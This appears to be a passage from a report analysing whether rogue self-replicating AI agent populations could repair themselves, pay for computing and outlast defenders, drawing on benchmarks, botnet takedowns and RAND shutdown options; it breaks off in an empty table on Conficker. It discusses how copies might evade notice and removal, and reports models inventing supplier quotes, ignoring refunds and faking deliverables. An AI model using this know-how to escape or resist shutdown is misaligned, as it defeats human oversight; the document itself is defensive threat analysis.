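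Copies would also have had to adapt to a new filter and new usage terms when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a filter that checks requests, to block the method that had alarmed the government. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the classifier might also flag legitimate coding and debugging more often than before, and that Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Copies need to debug to repair themselves, so they might have ended up using the weaker model for their most important work. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) reports that, under the new terms, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July and would need to use credits after that.

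A replicator that carries its own weights would have been unaffected on 12 June. A government can order a company to stop serving a model, but it can't recall files that people have already downloaded. However, such a replicator has to run a weaker model and gets no automatic upgrades. MacRumors reported that Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2 by November 2026. A copy that depends on the API could probably adopt the new model by changing the name of the model it calls.

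### Could better agents solve this?

Agents are improving quickly at this kind of work. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39% of chains. Opus 5 completed 62% in July's version, and Opus 5.5, from September, completed 67%. On *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues measured 36% for Opus 5 and 54% for Opus 5.5. Open-weight models are not far behind on software changes. GLM-5.3 completed 51% of the chains, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. They are further behind on repairing live services, where GLM-5.3's pass rate was about half of GPT-6 Astra's. Scepticism based on current failure rates may therefore soon be outdated.

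The agents in these tests also lacked the open internet access that a real copy would have. Cuadron and Gupta's agents worked offline, and Fu and colleagues let theirs reach little besides their models and sites that supply software packages. With open access, an agent could read the current manual, search for an error message, or find that thousands of other people had the same problem that morning. This would help most with changes to popular services, because somebody usually explains them within hours. It would help much less with a fault in the agent's own scaffold, especially if the agent had been rewriting it for months and no other copy of that version existed.

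The best reason to think agents could keep their software working is that only one copy has to find a repair, since it can pass the repair on to the rest. The *BOBA* results offer some support for this. The average model completed 51% of chains in a single attempt and 71% at least once in eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every chain, the second figure would have been 99.7%. The gap is large because each model kept failing the same chains. Using different models also has limits. All ten models failed the same 16% of chains on their first attempts, whereas independent failures would have left less than one chain unsolved on average.

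The population must also recognise which repairs worked. If a bad repair stops the copies that install it, those copies drop out without any copy having to judge the code. But a repair that damages only notes or backups leaves the copies running, so it could spread as fast as a good one. Having the copies review each other's repairs would help very little if they are right only 53% of the time.

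## Could the population pay for its own computing?

The agents in the copying and repair tests did not have to pay for their computing, so their success is not evidence that they could afford to keep running. A self-supporting copy that needed three attempts to repair itself would have to pay for the computing used in all three.

Qu and colleagues state the requirement as a break-even condition, which an agent has to meet over some period such as a week:

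expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference includes the cost of chips if the agent runs its own model. Tools are outside services, such as an image generator, and hosting is the server and its storage. Transaction fees are charges for moving money, and the last term is the cost of inference and tool use for work that earns nothing.

The cost of failed attempts is easy to underestimate. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, each success costs c/s on average. *Leaderboard Archive* (Android Developers, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its highest setting cost an average of $1,575 to run on a set of 30 tasks and solved 40% of them. That is about $52 per task, but $131 per solved task. In the same source, GPT-6 Astra cost $376 for 30 tasks and solved 28%, or about $13 per task and $45 per solved task.

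### A week on $200

Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his AI agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or about ten cents a post. They also cite a claim by the AI company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, which is about $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent with that income and that inference bill would have about $32 left.

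The $32 has to cover everything else. If a small server and a few paid tools cost $10 a week and fees take 3% of income, $16 remains. The agent already works around the clock, so it can't add hours to make up for failed work. If failures and retries cost it 8% of its income, they would use up the $16.

A short suspension of its account would also wipe out the agent's weekly surplus of $16. The agent earns about $1.19 an hour, so it would lose that much in a little over 13 hours if its bills continued. If it noticed the suspension, it could avoid most of that loss by not calling the model until the suspension ended. If the platform also withheld the week's $200 in earnings, the agent would need more than twelve normal weeks to make up the money.

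Even this budget is optimistic. The income and running cost figures come from different systems, and each was reported by someone with a reason to make the system look good. A dollar an hour is also far less than the strongest models cost to run. The Android tests cost about $22 an hour for Sonnet 5.5 and $48 an hour for GPT-6 Astra. A week of continuous work at $22 an hour would cost about $3,700, so an agent using Sonnet 5.5 would need work that pays much better than writing blog posts for ten cents each.

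### Sharing a server

A weight-carrying replicator that rents its hardware pays by the hour, even when it has no work. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. If the price rises in proportion, a server with eight of them costs $20 to $32 an hour, or $3,360 to $5,376 a week. An agent earning $200 a week could pay about 4% to 6% of that.

But one server can run a model for many agents at once. Much of the work of producing a token is reading the model's weights from memory, and the server can read them once to produce a token for every waiting agent. The cost per agent therefore falls roughly in proportion to the number of agents, until the server runs out of memory or becomes too slow.

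| Agents sharing an eight-GPU server | Weekly cost per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3,360 to $5,376 |
| 10 | $336 to $538 |
| 30 | $112 to $179 |
| 100 | $34 to $54 |

Agents that each earned $200 a week could cover the rent if 17 to 27 of them shared the server. The number that would fit depends on the model and on the length of their prompts, which also take up memory. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for the full version of GLM-5.2, so the agents would have to compress that model or choose a smaller one.

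Sharing a server also means that one missed payment stops every agent on it. And there must be enough paid work for all of them. A hundred blogging agents would have to publish more than 200,000 posts a week, and there is no reason to expect the last 100,000 to earn as much as the first 2,000.

### What freelance work would pay

The best evidence on whether agents can do better-paid work comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the 2.5% figure that Qu and colleagues use. It contains 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, most of which professionals had already done for clients. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The projects that the best agent completed in 2025 were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%,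 because it mostly succeeded at cheaper ones.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and newer models may do better. Part of the increase probably comes from more generous testing. The original tests had a spending limit of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, while the Center allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and used better scaffolds.

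The benchmark doesn't report profit, but the success rates, prices and spending limits allow a rough estimate. The average project paid $632.60 and the median project $200.

| Model | Projects completed | Expected revenue per attempt, average project | Expected revenue per attempt, $200 project | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
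| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |

The agents spent less than the limit on most projects, so their real costs were lower than the figures in the last column. Even so, expected revenue and inference costs seem to be similar. An agent that chose average projects at random might make a small profit or a loss, and on $200 projects it would have to spend far less than the limit to break even.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation, so a real agent could specialise in those rather than choose projects at random. It could also look for bigger jobs, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer.

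But an agent also has to know when its work is good enough to sell. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model it was supposed to build. An agent that sells work like this will get paid, but it will also get complaints from customers.

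The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent can find clients. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to a client, and the freelancers they recruited had verified accounts and an average of 89 previous jobs on Upwork. A new agent would have no such record. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this kind of benchmark are well-defined and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent could do a professional's whole job.

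### Running a business

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, comes closer to the break-even condition because it counts costs as well as revenue. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a starting balance of $500, a fee of $2 a day and a charge of $100 per million output tokens. It also reports that a run uses 60 to 100 million of these tokens, so the charge would come to between $6,000 and $10,000.

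Agents can now make money in the simulation. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had an average final balance of $11,182 in a version where three models ran competing machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

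Some of Opus 5's methods would work less well outside a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run it reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty. Real customers can ask their bank to reverse the charge, and a platform can close a seller's account after enough complaints.

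Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it "made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully". *Wall Street Journal* reporters later talked an agent running a kiosk in their newsroom into similarly bad decisions. It started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish before going broke.

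In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which a rogue copy could also do. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. It was the same model and had many of the same blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

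People still did much of the work. They stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. They also approved every purchase, because Claudius had no access to a payment system. Anthropic reports the shop's profit margins but not the cost of the model calls, so the shop may have made money on snacks and still failed the break-even condition.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After about four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent of $7,500 a month would explain almost half of that. Another agent's café in Stockholm, also an Andon Labs project, seems to have attracted more customers. PYMNTS's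 *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports a boom within two weeks, though the café could still have been losing money.

A rogue population would be unwise to open a shop when most digital work needs no rent or shelves. The shops are still evidence of the agents' judgement, because agents that give discounts to anyone who asks would have the same trouble with online clients.

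### Accounts, chargebacks and contracts

Luna had help that a rogue agent would lack. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and supplied a corporate credit card. The employees legally work for Andon Labs too, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. When an employee needed an advance on her wages, Luna offered to send it through the payment app Venmo, although Luna had no Venmo account.

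Without a company behind it, an agent faces four problems that better programming doesn't solve. Banks, payment companies and many freelance platforms check their customers' identity, and an agent has no identity to show them. If it gets past the check, the company can freeze the account later, often with the agent's money in it. Customers who pay by card can dispute the payment, and the bank may reverse it (a chargeback) weeks after the agent has spent the money on inference. Businesses often want to deal with a person or company that can sign a contract, issue an invoice and be sued. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor.

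Cryptocurrency is the usual answer, and it solves part of the problem. An agent can create a wallet without a bank, and whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money. Qu and colleagues point out that some companies already accept cryptocurrency for model calls and computing, so an agent paid in cryptocurrency could cover its bills without a bank account.

| Obstacle | What cryptocurrency changes | What remains |
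|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A wallet needs no documents | Many platforms, hosts and currency exchanges still ask for them |
| Frozen accounts | Nobody can disable the wallet itself | Platforms can withhold earnings, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them |
| Chargebacks | Nobody can reverse a payment to the agent | The agent can't recover money it loses to a fraud or a mistake |
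| No legal counterparty | Nothing | Somebody still has to sign the contract |

The main difficulty is finding customers who pay in cryptocurrency. Most people who hire freelancers expect to pay by card or through a platform that protects them if the work is bad. A stranger, human or AI, who wants an irreversible payment and won't give a name looks like a fraudster. An agent that depends on cryptocurrency is therefore likely to be limited to selling to people who already use it, or speculating in it. Those markets are much smaller and less stable than freelance work as a whole.

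An agent could instead hire a person to hold the accounts and sign the contracts in return for a share of the income. This would remove most of the obstacles, but that person would control the money, and the agent couldn't sue if they kept it.

### Is a narrow niche enough?

Qu and colleagues think the difficult economics help explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But they also argue that narrow or occasional profit is enough, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable. Although sceptical about AI doom, Rohlf (2024) is more optimistic about income in *AI Replication*. He thinks that pennies per transaction may be enough for a machine that works day and night, and that legitimate work would probably more than cover an agent's running costs. He also mentions rewards for reporting security flaws, which can reach tens of thousands of dollars.

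A narrow niche could well support a few agents but can easily be too small for a large population. At a dollar an hour each, thirty copies would need about $260,000 a year, the income of a very small firm. The imagined population of 200 copies would need about $1.7 million, and the 100,000 agents in Ånestrand's scenario would need almost $900 million.

The effect of falling costs is less clear than Qu and colleagues suggest. Cheaper inference lowers a rogue agent's costs, but it also lowers them for every company that uses agents to sell the same work, and for clients who can run an agent themselves. Qu and colleagues also expect agents to push down pay for standardised digital tasks. If competition brings prices close to the costs of legitimate businesses, rogue agents will be among the first to become unprofitable, because they also have to cope with frozen accounts and irreversible losses.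 They would do best in work that legitimate companies avoid.

An agent has to at least break even over the long run, but it also needs savings to cover unprofitable weeks. Suppose that an agent has an average surplus of $16 a week, as in the earlier budget, and that its weekly results vary with a standard deviation of $150. If good and bad weeks are independent, the chance that it will ever run out of money is approximately e^(−2mB/s²), where m is the average surplus, s is the standard deviation and B is the amount it has saved. The chance is about 75% with $200 saved and 24% with $1,000. Getting it below 1% would take more than $3,200, which the agent would need nearly four years to save at $16 a week.

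Copies could pool their money. If 100 of them put $200 each into one wallet and their bad weeks came at different times, the chance of running out would be practically zero. But a change in one platform's rules could reduce all their incomes at once, and anyone who tricked a single copy into handing over the wallet's key could take everything.

An agent can also spend less when it earns less. Rohlf observes that it would know how long its resources would last, and could extend that time by accepting less accuracy in its work. An API-dependent replicator can also stop calling its model. If it then pays only $5 a week for a server, $200 lasts 40 weeks instead of just over one. A population could survive long unprofitable periods this way, as long as a few copies kept working and could tell when to restart the others. A weight-carrying replicator would have to give up its expensive server and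 rent another one later, perhaps from a company that had since started to check identities.

This makes Qu and colleagues' reply fairly convincing for a small API-dependent population that starts with some savings and has found work it does well. The reply is much weaker for a large population, or for agents that rent powerful hardware. No public test has yet required an agent to find its own customers, collect the money and pay its full inference bill for a year.

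### Letting somebody else pay

A population that ran on hijacked machines, as the Toronto group's worm did inside its test network, would avoid most of its computing bill. It could also earn money through crime. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to run the 200 imagined copies for almost three years. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue might drift into illegal work because it pays better, even if nobody designed it to.

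But the owners of hijacked machines want them back, and Rohlf notes that crime attracts police and security researchers, who would have little reason to look for an agent that writes blog posts. A population that runs on hijacked machines therefore has to replace its copies more often.

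## Would defenders remove copies faster than they are replaced?

The owners of hijacked machines have a reason to remove copies, and hosting companies, model providers and the police may want them gone too. The copying experiments suggest that capable agents could easily replace copies that fail by accident, but defenders can increase their efforts when copies keep coming back.

### Who can remove a copy

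Each defender can reach some copies and not others, mainly depending on who runs the model.

| Who | API-dependent replicator | Weight-carrying replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can stop every copy that calls its models | Has no control over the copies |
| Hosting company | Can close the servers it rents to the copies | Can close rented servers, but not hijacked devices |
| Payment firm | Can freeze money for model calls and servers | Can do the same to copies that rent hardware; hijacked devices need no payments |
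| Network operator | Can cut a copy off from its model, which stops it | Can cut a copy off from other machines, but the copy may keep running |
| Device owner | Can wipe or unplug one device | Can wipe or unplug one device |
| Police | Can get a court to order any of these companies to act | Can seize servers, but need help from many owners and countries to clean scattered devices |

Only the model provider can stop a whole population at once. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly this can happen, although Anthropic had to cut off its ordinary customers too. Providers usually act against particular accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and influence campaigns. People ran these operations, but a provider can close an agent's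 account in the same way. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so we can't infer from them what share of misuse it catches.

A provider that recognised one rogue copy could search its records for others, since copies built from the same files are likely to send similar requests. The provider might then end the population by closing every linked account.

Nobody has comparable records for a population of agents that carry their own model weights. If a thousand copies ran on hijacked television boxes, those boxes could belong to a thousand different people in dozens of countries, most of whom would not know that anything was wrong. Network operators can reach many of these devices at once. In December 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security ordered internet providers to redirect traffic from up to 30,000 devices, including streaming boxes, that were sold with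 malware installed. This left the malware on the devices but cut it off from its controllers, which an agent that runs its own model would not have.

### What happened to botnets

The closest comparison with measured data is the botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take orders from a human operator. Police and security companies have been dismantling botnets for years, with mixed results.

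GameOver Zeus was a botnet that stole people's banking details. The US Justice Department estimated that it included between 500,000 and a million machines and caused more than $100 million in losses. The machines passed messages to each other, so defenders could not stop the network by seizing one server. In January 2013, security researchers took control of 99% of it, as they later told *Wired*, but they missed a small number of machines that were still in contact with the operator's servers. By the second week, the operator had sent an update to the whole network and regained control.

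Police and companies from more than ten countries tried again in mid-2014 and succeeded. The Justice Department reported in July that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active machines. Cleaning the machines took much longer. About six weeks after the operation began, the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%, or about 1% a day. The criminals released a rebuilt version in July, but in its first weeks it infected only a small fraction as many machines as the original had.

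The botnet TrickBot gives a more direct comparison of removal and replacement. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners identified 69 of its main servers and disabled 62 of them. TrickBot's operators then set up 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. Within about a week, they had disabled 94% of the servers they had identified. But TrickBot survived, and its operators later helped revive another botnet.

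That other botnet was Emotet, through which criminals installed each other's malware. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of several hundred of its servers. According to the Justice Department, Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the previous nine or ten months. In April the police used Emotet's own update system to delete it from the machines still infected. Emotet was gone until November, when TrickBot began to install a new version of it. By March 2022, researchers at the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. The two counts used different methods, but the new network was clearly much smaller than the old one.

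| Botnet | What defenders achieved | What happened afterwards | Who rebuilt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2013 | Control of 99% of the network | The operator regained control by the second week | Its operator |
| TrickBot, 2020 | 94% of the identified servers disabled | It survived | Its operators |
| Emotet, 2021 | Control of the servers, then mass deletion | It returned after ten months at a smaller size | Its operators, with TrickBot's help |
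| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Control of nearly all active machines | A new version appeared within weeks but stayed small at first | Criminals using the old code |

People carried out all of these recoveries. The operators of TrickBot and Emotet rented servers, wrote new versions and made arrangements with other criminals. Some botnet software, such as Conficker, has kept running after its operators left, but it did not have to reorganise itself after losing its servers.

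AI agents could probably do some of this work. Renting and setting up 59 servers in a week is similar to tasks that AISI found agents already did well in early 2025. Emotet's return would be harder to imitate. Its operators could come back after ten months without a working network because losing their servers did not stop them from thinking, planning or spending their savings. A rogue population has nobody outside it who can wait and try again, so if defenders remove every copy, including dormant ones, it cannot return unless a person releases it again.

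### Removing agents that need no orders

Most of these botnet takedowns worked by cutting the infected machines off from the people who gave them orders. The malware usually stayed on the machines but could do little without instructions. An agent that carries its own weights can decide for itself what to do next, so defenders would have to clean, replace or unplug the machines themselves, which was the slow part of the GameOver Zeus operation.

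We can estimate how fast defenders would have to remove copies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic expects an early replicator to take roughly a day to double its numbers. The set-up times in the television-box experiments suggest that several days might be more realistic for cheap hardware. The table shows how much defenders would have to remove to stop a population from growing, and how long the population would take to recover if they removed 99% of it and then stopped.

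| Time to double | Share of copies defenders must remove each day | Time to recover from losing 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | About a week |
| 7 days | 9% | About 7 weeks |
| 30 days | 2.3% | About 7 months |

Removing 1% of copies a day would not stop growth in any of the three cases, because that rate is only enough for a population that would otherwise take ten weeks or more to double.

The comparison is a little unfair to defenders. By July 2014 they had cut GameOver Zeus off from its operator, so cleaning the remaining machines was less urgent. They would probably work faster if every machine they left alone could produce another copy. The doubling times also hold only if there are always more suitable machines to take over. A population that has reached most of the badly secured devices will grow more slowly, and if owners fix the weakness that let the copies in, the copies can't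 use those machines again.

Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and similar devices, constantly lost machines because restarting a device erased it. But most owners left the same weak passwords in place, so Mirai soon got back in. Researchers found that it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of the autumn of 2016. Mirai replaced its losses without any intelligence, but people wrote the later versions for new kinds of device, after its creators published the code. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat from AI replicators as less novel than it seems. Mirai supports that view of how they would spread, although an agent that could adapt itself to a new device would be new.

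Hosting companies can remove copies much faster than device owners can. They can close an account in minutes, and they have a record of which other servers the same customer rents. This makes rented servers risky for a population that defenders have started to look for, even if the agents pay their bills.

Agents that cooperate may also make themselves easier to remove. The police could delete Emotet from so many machines because the machines accepted whatever its servers sent. A population that distributes repairs from one trusted source would have a similar weakness, since whoever controlled that source could shut down every copy that used it. Copies that share nothing would avoid this weakness but would each have to work out every repair alone.

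### Are large models too conspicuous?

Several security specialists expect defenders to notice a population of agents that carries its own model weights before it spreads far, because the files are so large. In comments on the Palisade study reported by Futurism, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, pointed out that the agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each machine it took over. He compared this to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". He also thought that the test environments were often too soft, and that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

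Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it would need too much computing. Moving the files is difficult, and each copy also needs expensive chips. Someone who pays for those chips is likely to notice another program using much of their capacity.

The larger Qwen model's 119-gigabyte file takes about 16 minutes to transfer at a gigabit per second, a fast office connection, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. If a company has software that watches for unusual transfers, that is plenty of time to raise an alarm, and it might be enough for someone to stop the transfer.

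One reply is that smaller models may be good enough. At two bytes per parameter, the Qwen model that copied itself across four countries takes up about 54 gigabytes, and a nine-billion-parameter model takes up about 18. Both are still large files for a worm, though the smaller one is no bigger than some video games.

Running a smaller model makes a population harder for defenders to notice but worse at maintaining itself, so its copies may break down more often. On the repair benchmarks, even the best models fall well short of the reliability a copy would need, and models small enough for household devices would do worse.

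In one design that Zhou and Freeman describe, a new copy downloads an open-weight model from a public repository instead of getting the weights from the previous machine. This avoids the transfer between hijacked machines that O'Reilly had in mind, although the new machine still has to receive the whole file. It also makes the population dependent on the repository, whose operators could refuse the download or tell investigators where the requests came from. If downloads were blocked, copies that already had the weights would keep running, but lost copies would be harder to replace.

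The strongest reply to the sceptics is that they are mainly thinking of company networks, where somebody is paid to watch the traffic, while almost nobody watches it at home. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says that Anthropic concentrated on television boxes, smart appliances and similar devices because they are often poorly secured. The argument that copies would be noticed is strong for a large model in a well-run company, but much weaker for a small model on a device that its owner hasn't thought about since buying it.

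### Is there really no switch?

Anthropic's main point about removal is that a population on scattered devices has "no centralised point to shut off". Its warning got a mixed reception. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", according to a Reuters story that the Otago Daily Times ran as *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. He called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration".

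Other experts in the same story were more concerned. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, agreed that there might be no single place to shut such a system down, and worried about a worm that could improvise new ways to take over devices. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it made sense to treat the post more as a hypothetical than a prediction, since nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is.

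Martin has a point about how serious the threat is at present, since even a huge fleet of television boxes would have little computing power. Anthropic also sells AI models, so it has some interest in people thinking they are powerful. But his objection doesn't show that defenders could get rid of the copies.

Defenders can also disable some networks that have no central switch. GameOver Zeus was built to avoid having one, but defenders still disabled it because its machines depended on someone's orders. With AI agents, defenders would look for some other shared dependency, such as a repository, a payment service or a single GPU machine that runs the model for dozens of weaker devices. They would have to remove the population device by device only if it had no such dependency.

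A mixed population could be even harder to remove. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes Anthropic as saying a realistic worst case might be a swarm of different models on different hardware, with several ways of replicating. A model provider could then stop some copies and hosting companies could stop others, but the survivors might rebuild the rest. Anthropic presents this as a possibility that goes beyond its experiments.

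### What a government could do in an emergency

If the ordinary methods failed, a government might consider more drastic ones. A paper from the American research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States could conceivably use worldwide, on its own and at short notice.

The most destructive option would be to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, nobody knows how many computers would stop working. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and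 large data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt finance, public safety, industrial control systems and much else. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that routes traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and disconnecting the physical links. The directory might be the most practical target for the United States, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters there. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might manage without the directory. The physical links are too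 numerous to cut completely. There are more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it.

These shutdowns might stop the AI from spreading or coordinating, but they would not delete any copies. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

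The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some might compete with it for computing power, an idea Vermeer calls "digital vermin". Others would hunt for copies and delete them. These programs might escape human control themselves, and restrictions meant to prevent that could leave them too weak to win. But they would have a large advantage in computing power, because their operators could give them entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to find it on scattered devices. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but it is also highly speculative.

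He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread around the world. He also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because action by one country at short notice is risky and likely to be insufficient. Since there may be no good way to end such a crisis, he considers preventing it all the more important.

These conclusions apply to a much more capable opponent than a few thousand copies on television boxes. Vermeer assumes that the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat and may be able to survive and function without human maintainers. He also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, which he says are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that one country could quickly remove a powerful global population, but it doesn't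 show that hosts, network operators and police would fail against a smaller one if they worked on it for months.

The options would also affect upkeep in ways that Vermeer doesn't discuss. An internet shutdown would immediately stop every copy that calls a hosted model. Copies that carry their own weights could keep running, but they couldn't download repairs or replace themselves on distant machines. If the shutdown lasted for weeks, a population with a high failure rate might shrink considerably without anyone deleting it. But a shutdown that long would be extremely expensive, and modern societies would struggle to tolerate it.

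### Quiet populations and harmful ones

How fast a population loses copies will depend a great deal on what the copies do, because defenders respond more forcefully to some unwanted programs than to others. Police in more than ten countries turned their attention to the GameOver Zeus botnet after it had cost people over $100 million, and the US government later offered a $3 million reward for information leading to its alleged operator. For ordinary spam, providers usually just send a form letter and suspend the account.

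Complaints to hosting companies are the simplest way to get copies removed. Suppose each complaint about a copy has a 20% chance of leading the company to close its account. A copy that draws one complaint a year has less than a 2% chance of being shut down in any month. With one complaint a week, the chance rises to about 62%, and each surviving copy would have to produce about 1.6 new ones a month to keep the population level. The percentages are invented, but the gap between the two cases would be large under most reasonable assumptions.

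Police operations work differently because they have a high fixed cost. Identifying servers, getting court orders and coordinating several countries takes months of work, whether the target has a thousand machines or a million. An operation that costs $5 million would make little sense against 200 copies that each do $1,000 of harm a year, but it would clearly be worthwhile against 100,000 such copies, which would do $100 million of harm a year. A population can therefore prompt a major operation just by growing, even if each copy behaves no worse than before.

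Defenders also have other priorities. Watkins told Live Science that self-replicating AI is probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other familiar crimes. If most security teams agree with him, a population that did harmless paid work and caused few complaints might face little more than routine account checks. Committing crimes would get its copies removed much faster. The removal rate for a population that hijacked machines but did nothing else would fall somewhere in between, because hijacking is illegal but many owners would never notice it.

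A harmful minority could expose the rest. Investigators who capture one copy can study its files and search for the same files elsewhere. If ten copies out of 200 caused harm, defenders might also remove the 190 quiet ones. Alternatively, defenders might remove only the copies that cause trouble. The survivors would then tend to be quiet, and the population would become less harmful and harder to find over time.

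Governments might also respond to a rogue population that has done no harm. Hardly anybody would care about a botnet that did no damage, but the discovery of AI agents running with no one in control could alarm the public even if they were only writing product descriptions. An effective response would still take time to organise. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Officials can't easily decide which company, country or court to contact until they know whether the agents still have an operator.

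## Has any program or agent kept going after its operators left?

At least one program has kept running for years after its creators lost control of it, but it was much simpler than an AI agent. The AI agents best known for their independence all had people supplying computing, money or both. Five questions help compare these cases: who paid, who did the repairs, what did it depend on, how long did it last, and what could it still do?

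### Conficker

Researchers first detected Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. A third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The worm's creators released improved versions in December 2008 and March 2009. In April 2009 they used some of the infected machines to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

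By then, a group of companies and researchers was taking over the internet addresses that machines infected with Conficker checked for instructions. Small mistakes by the group twice let the worm's creators back in briefly, but they then lost control of it and abandoned it. A year later, the security researcher Mikko Hypponen called it a "headless botnet", as Prince reported in *Conficker* (2010).

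The Conficker worm kept going without its operators. eWeek reported an October 2009 count by the group fighting it, and DiMino (2009), of the security organisation Shadowserver, announced another count that December. The security company Trend Micro published figures for how often its own products found the worm.

| Period | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
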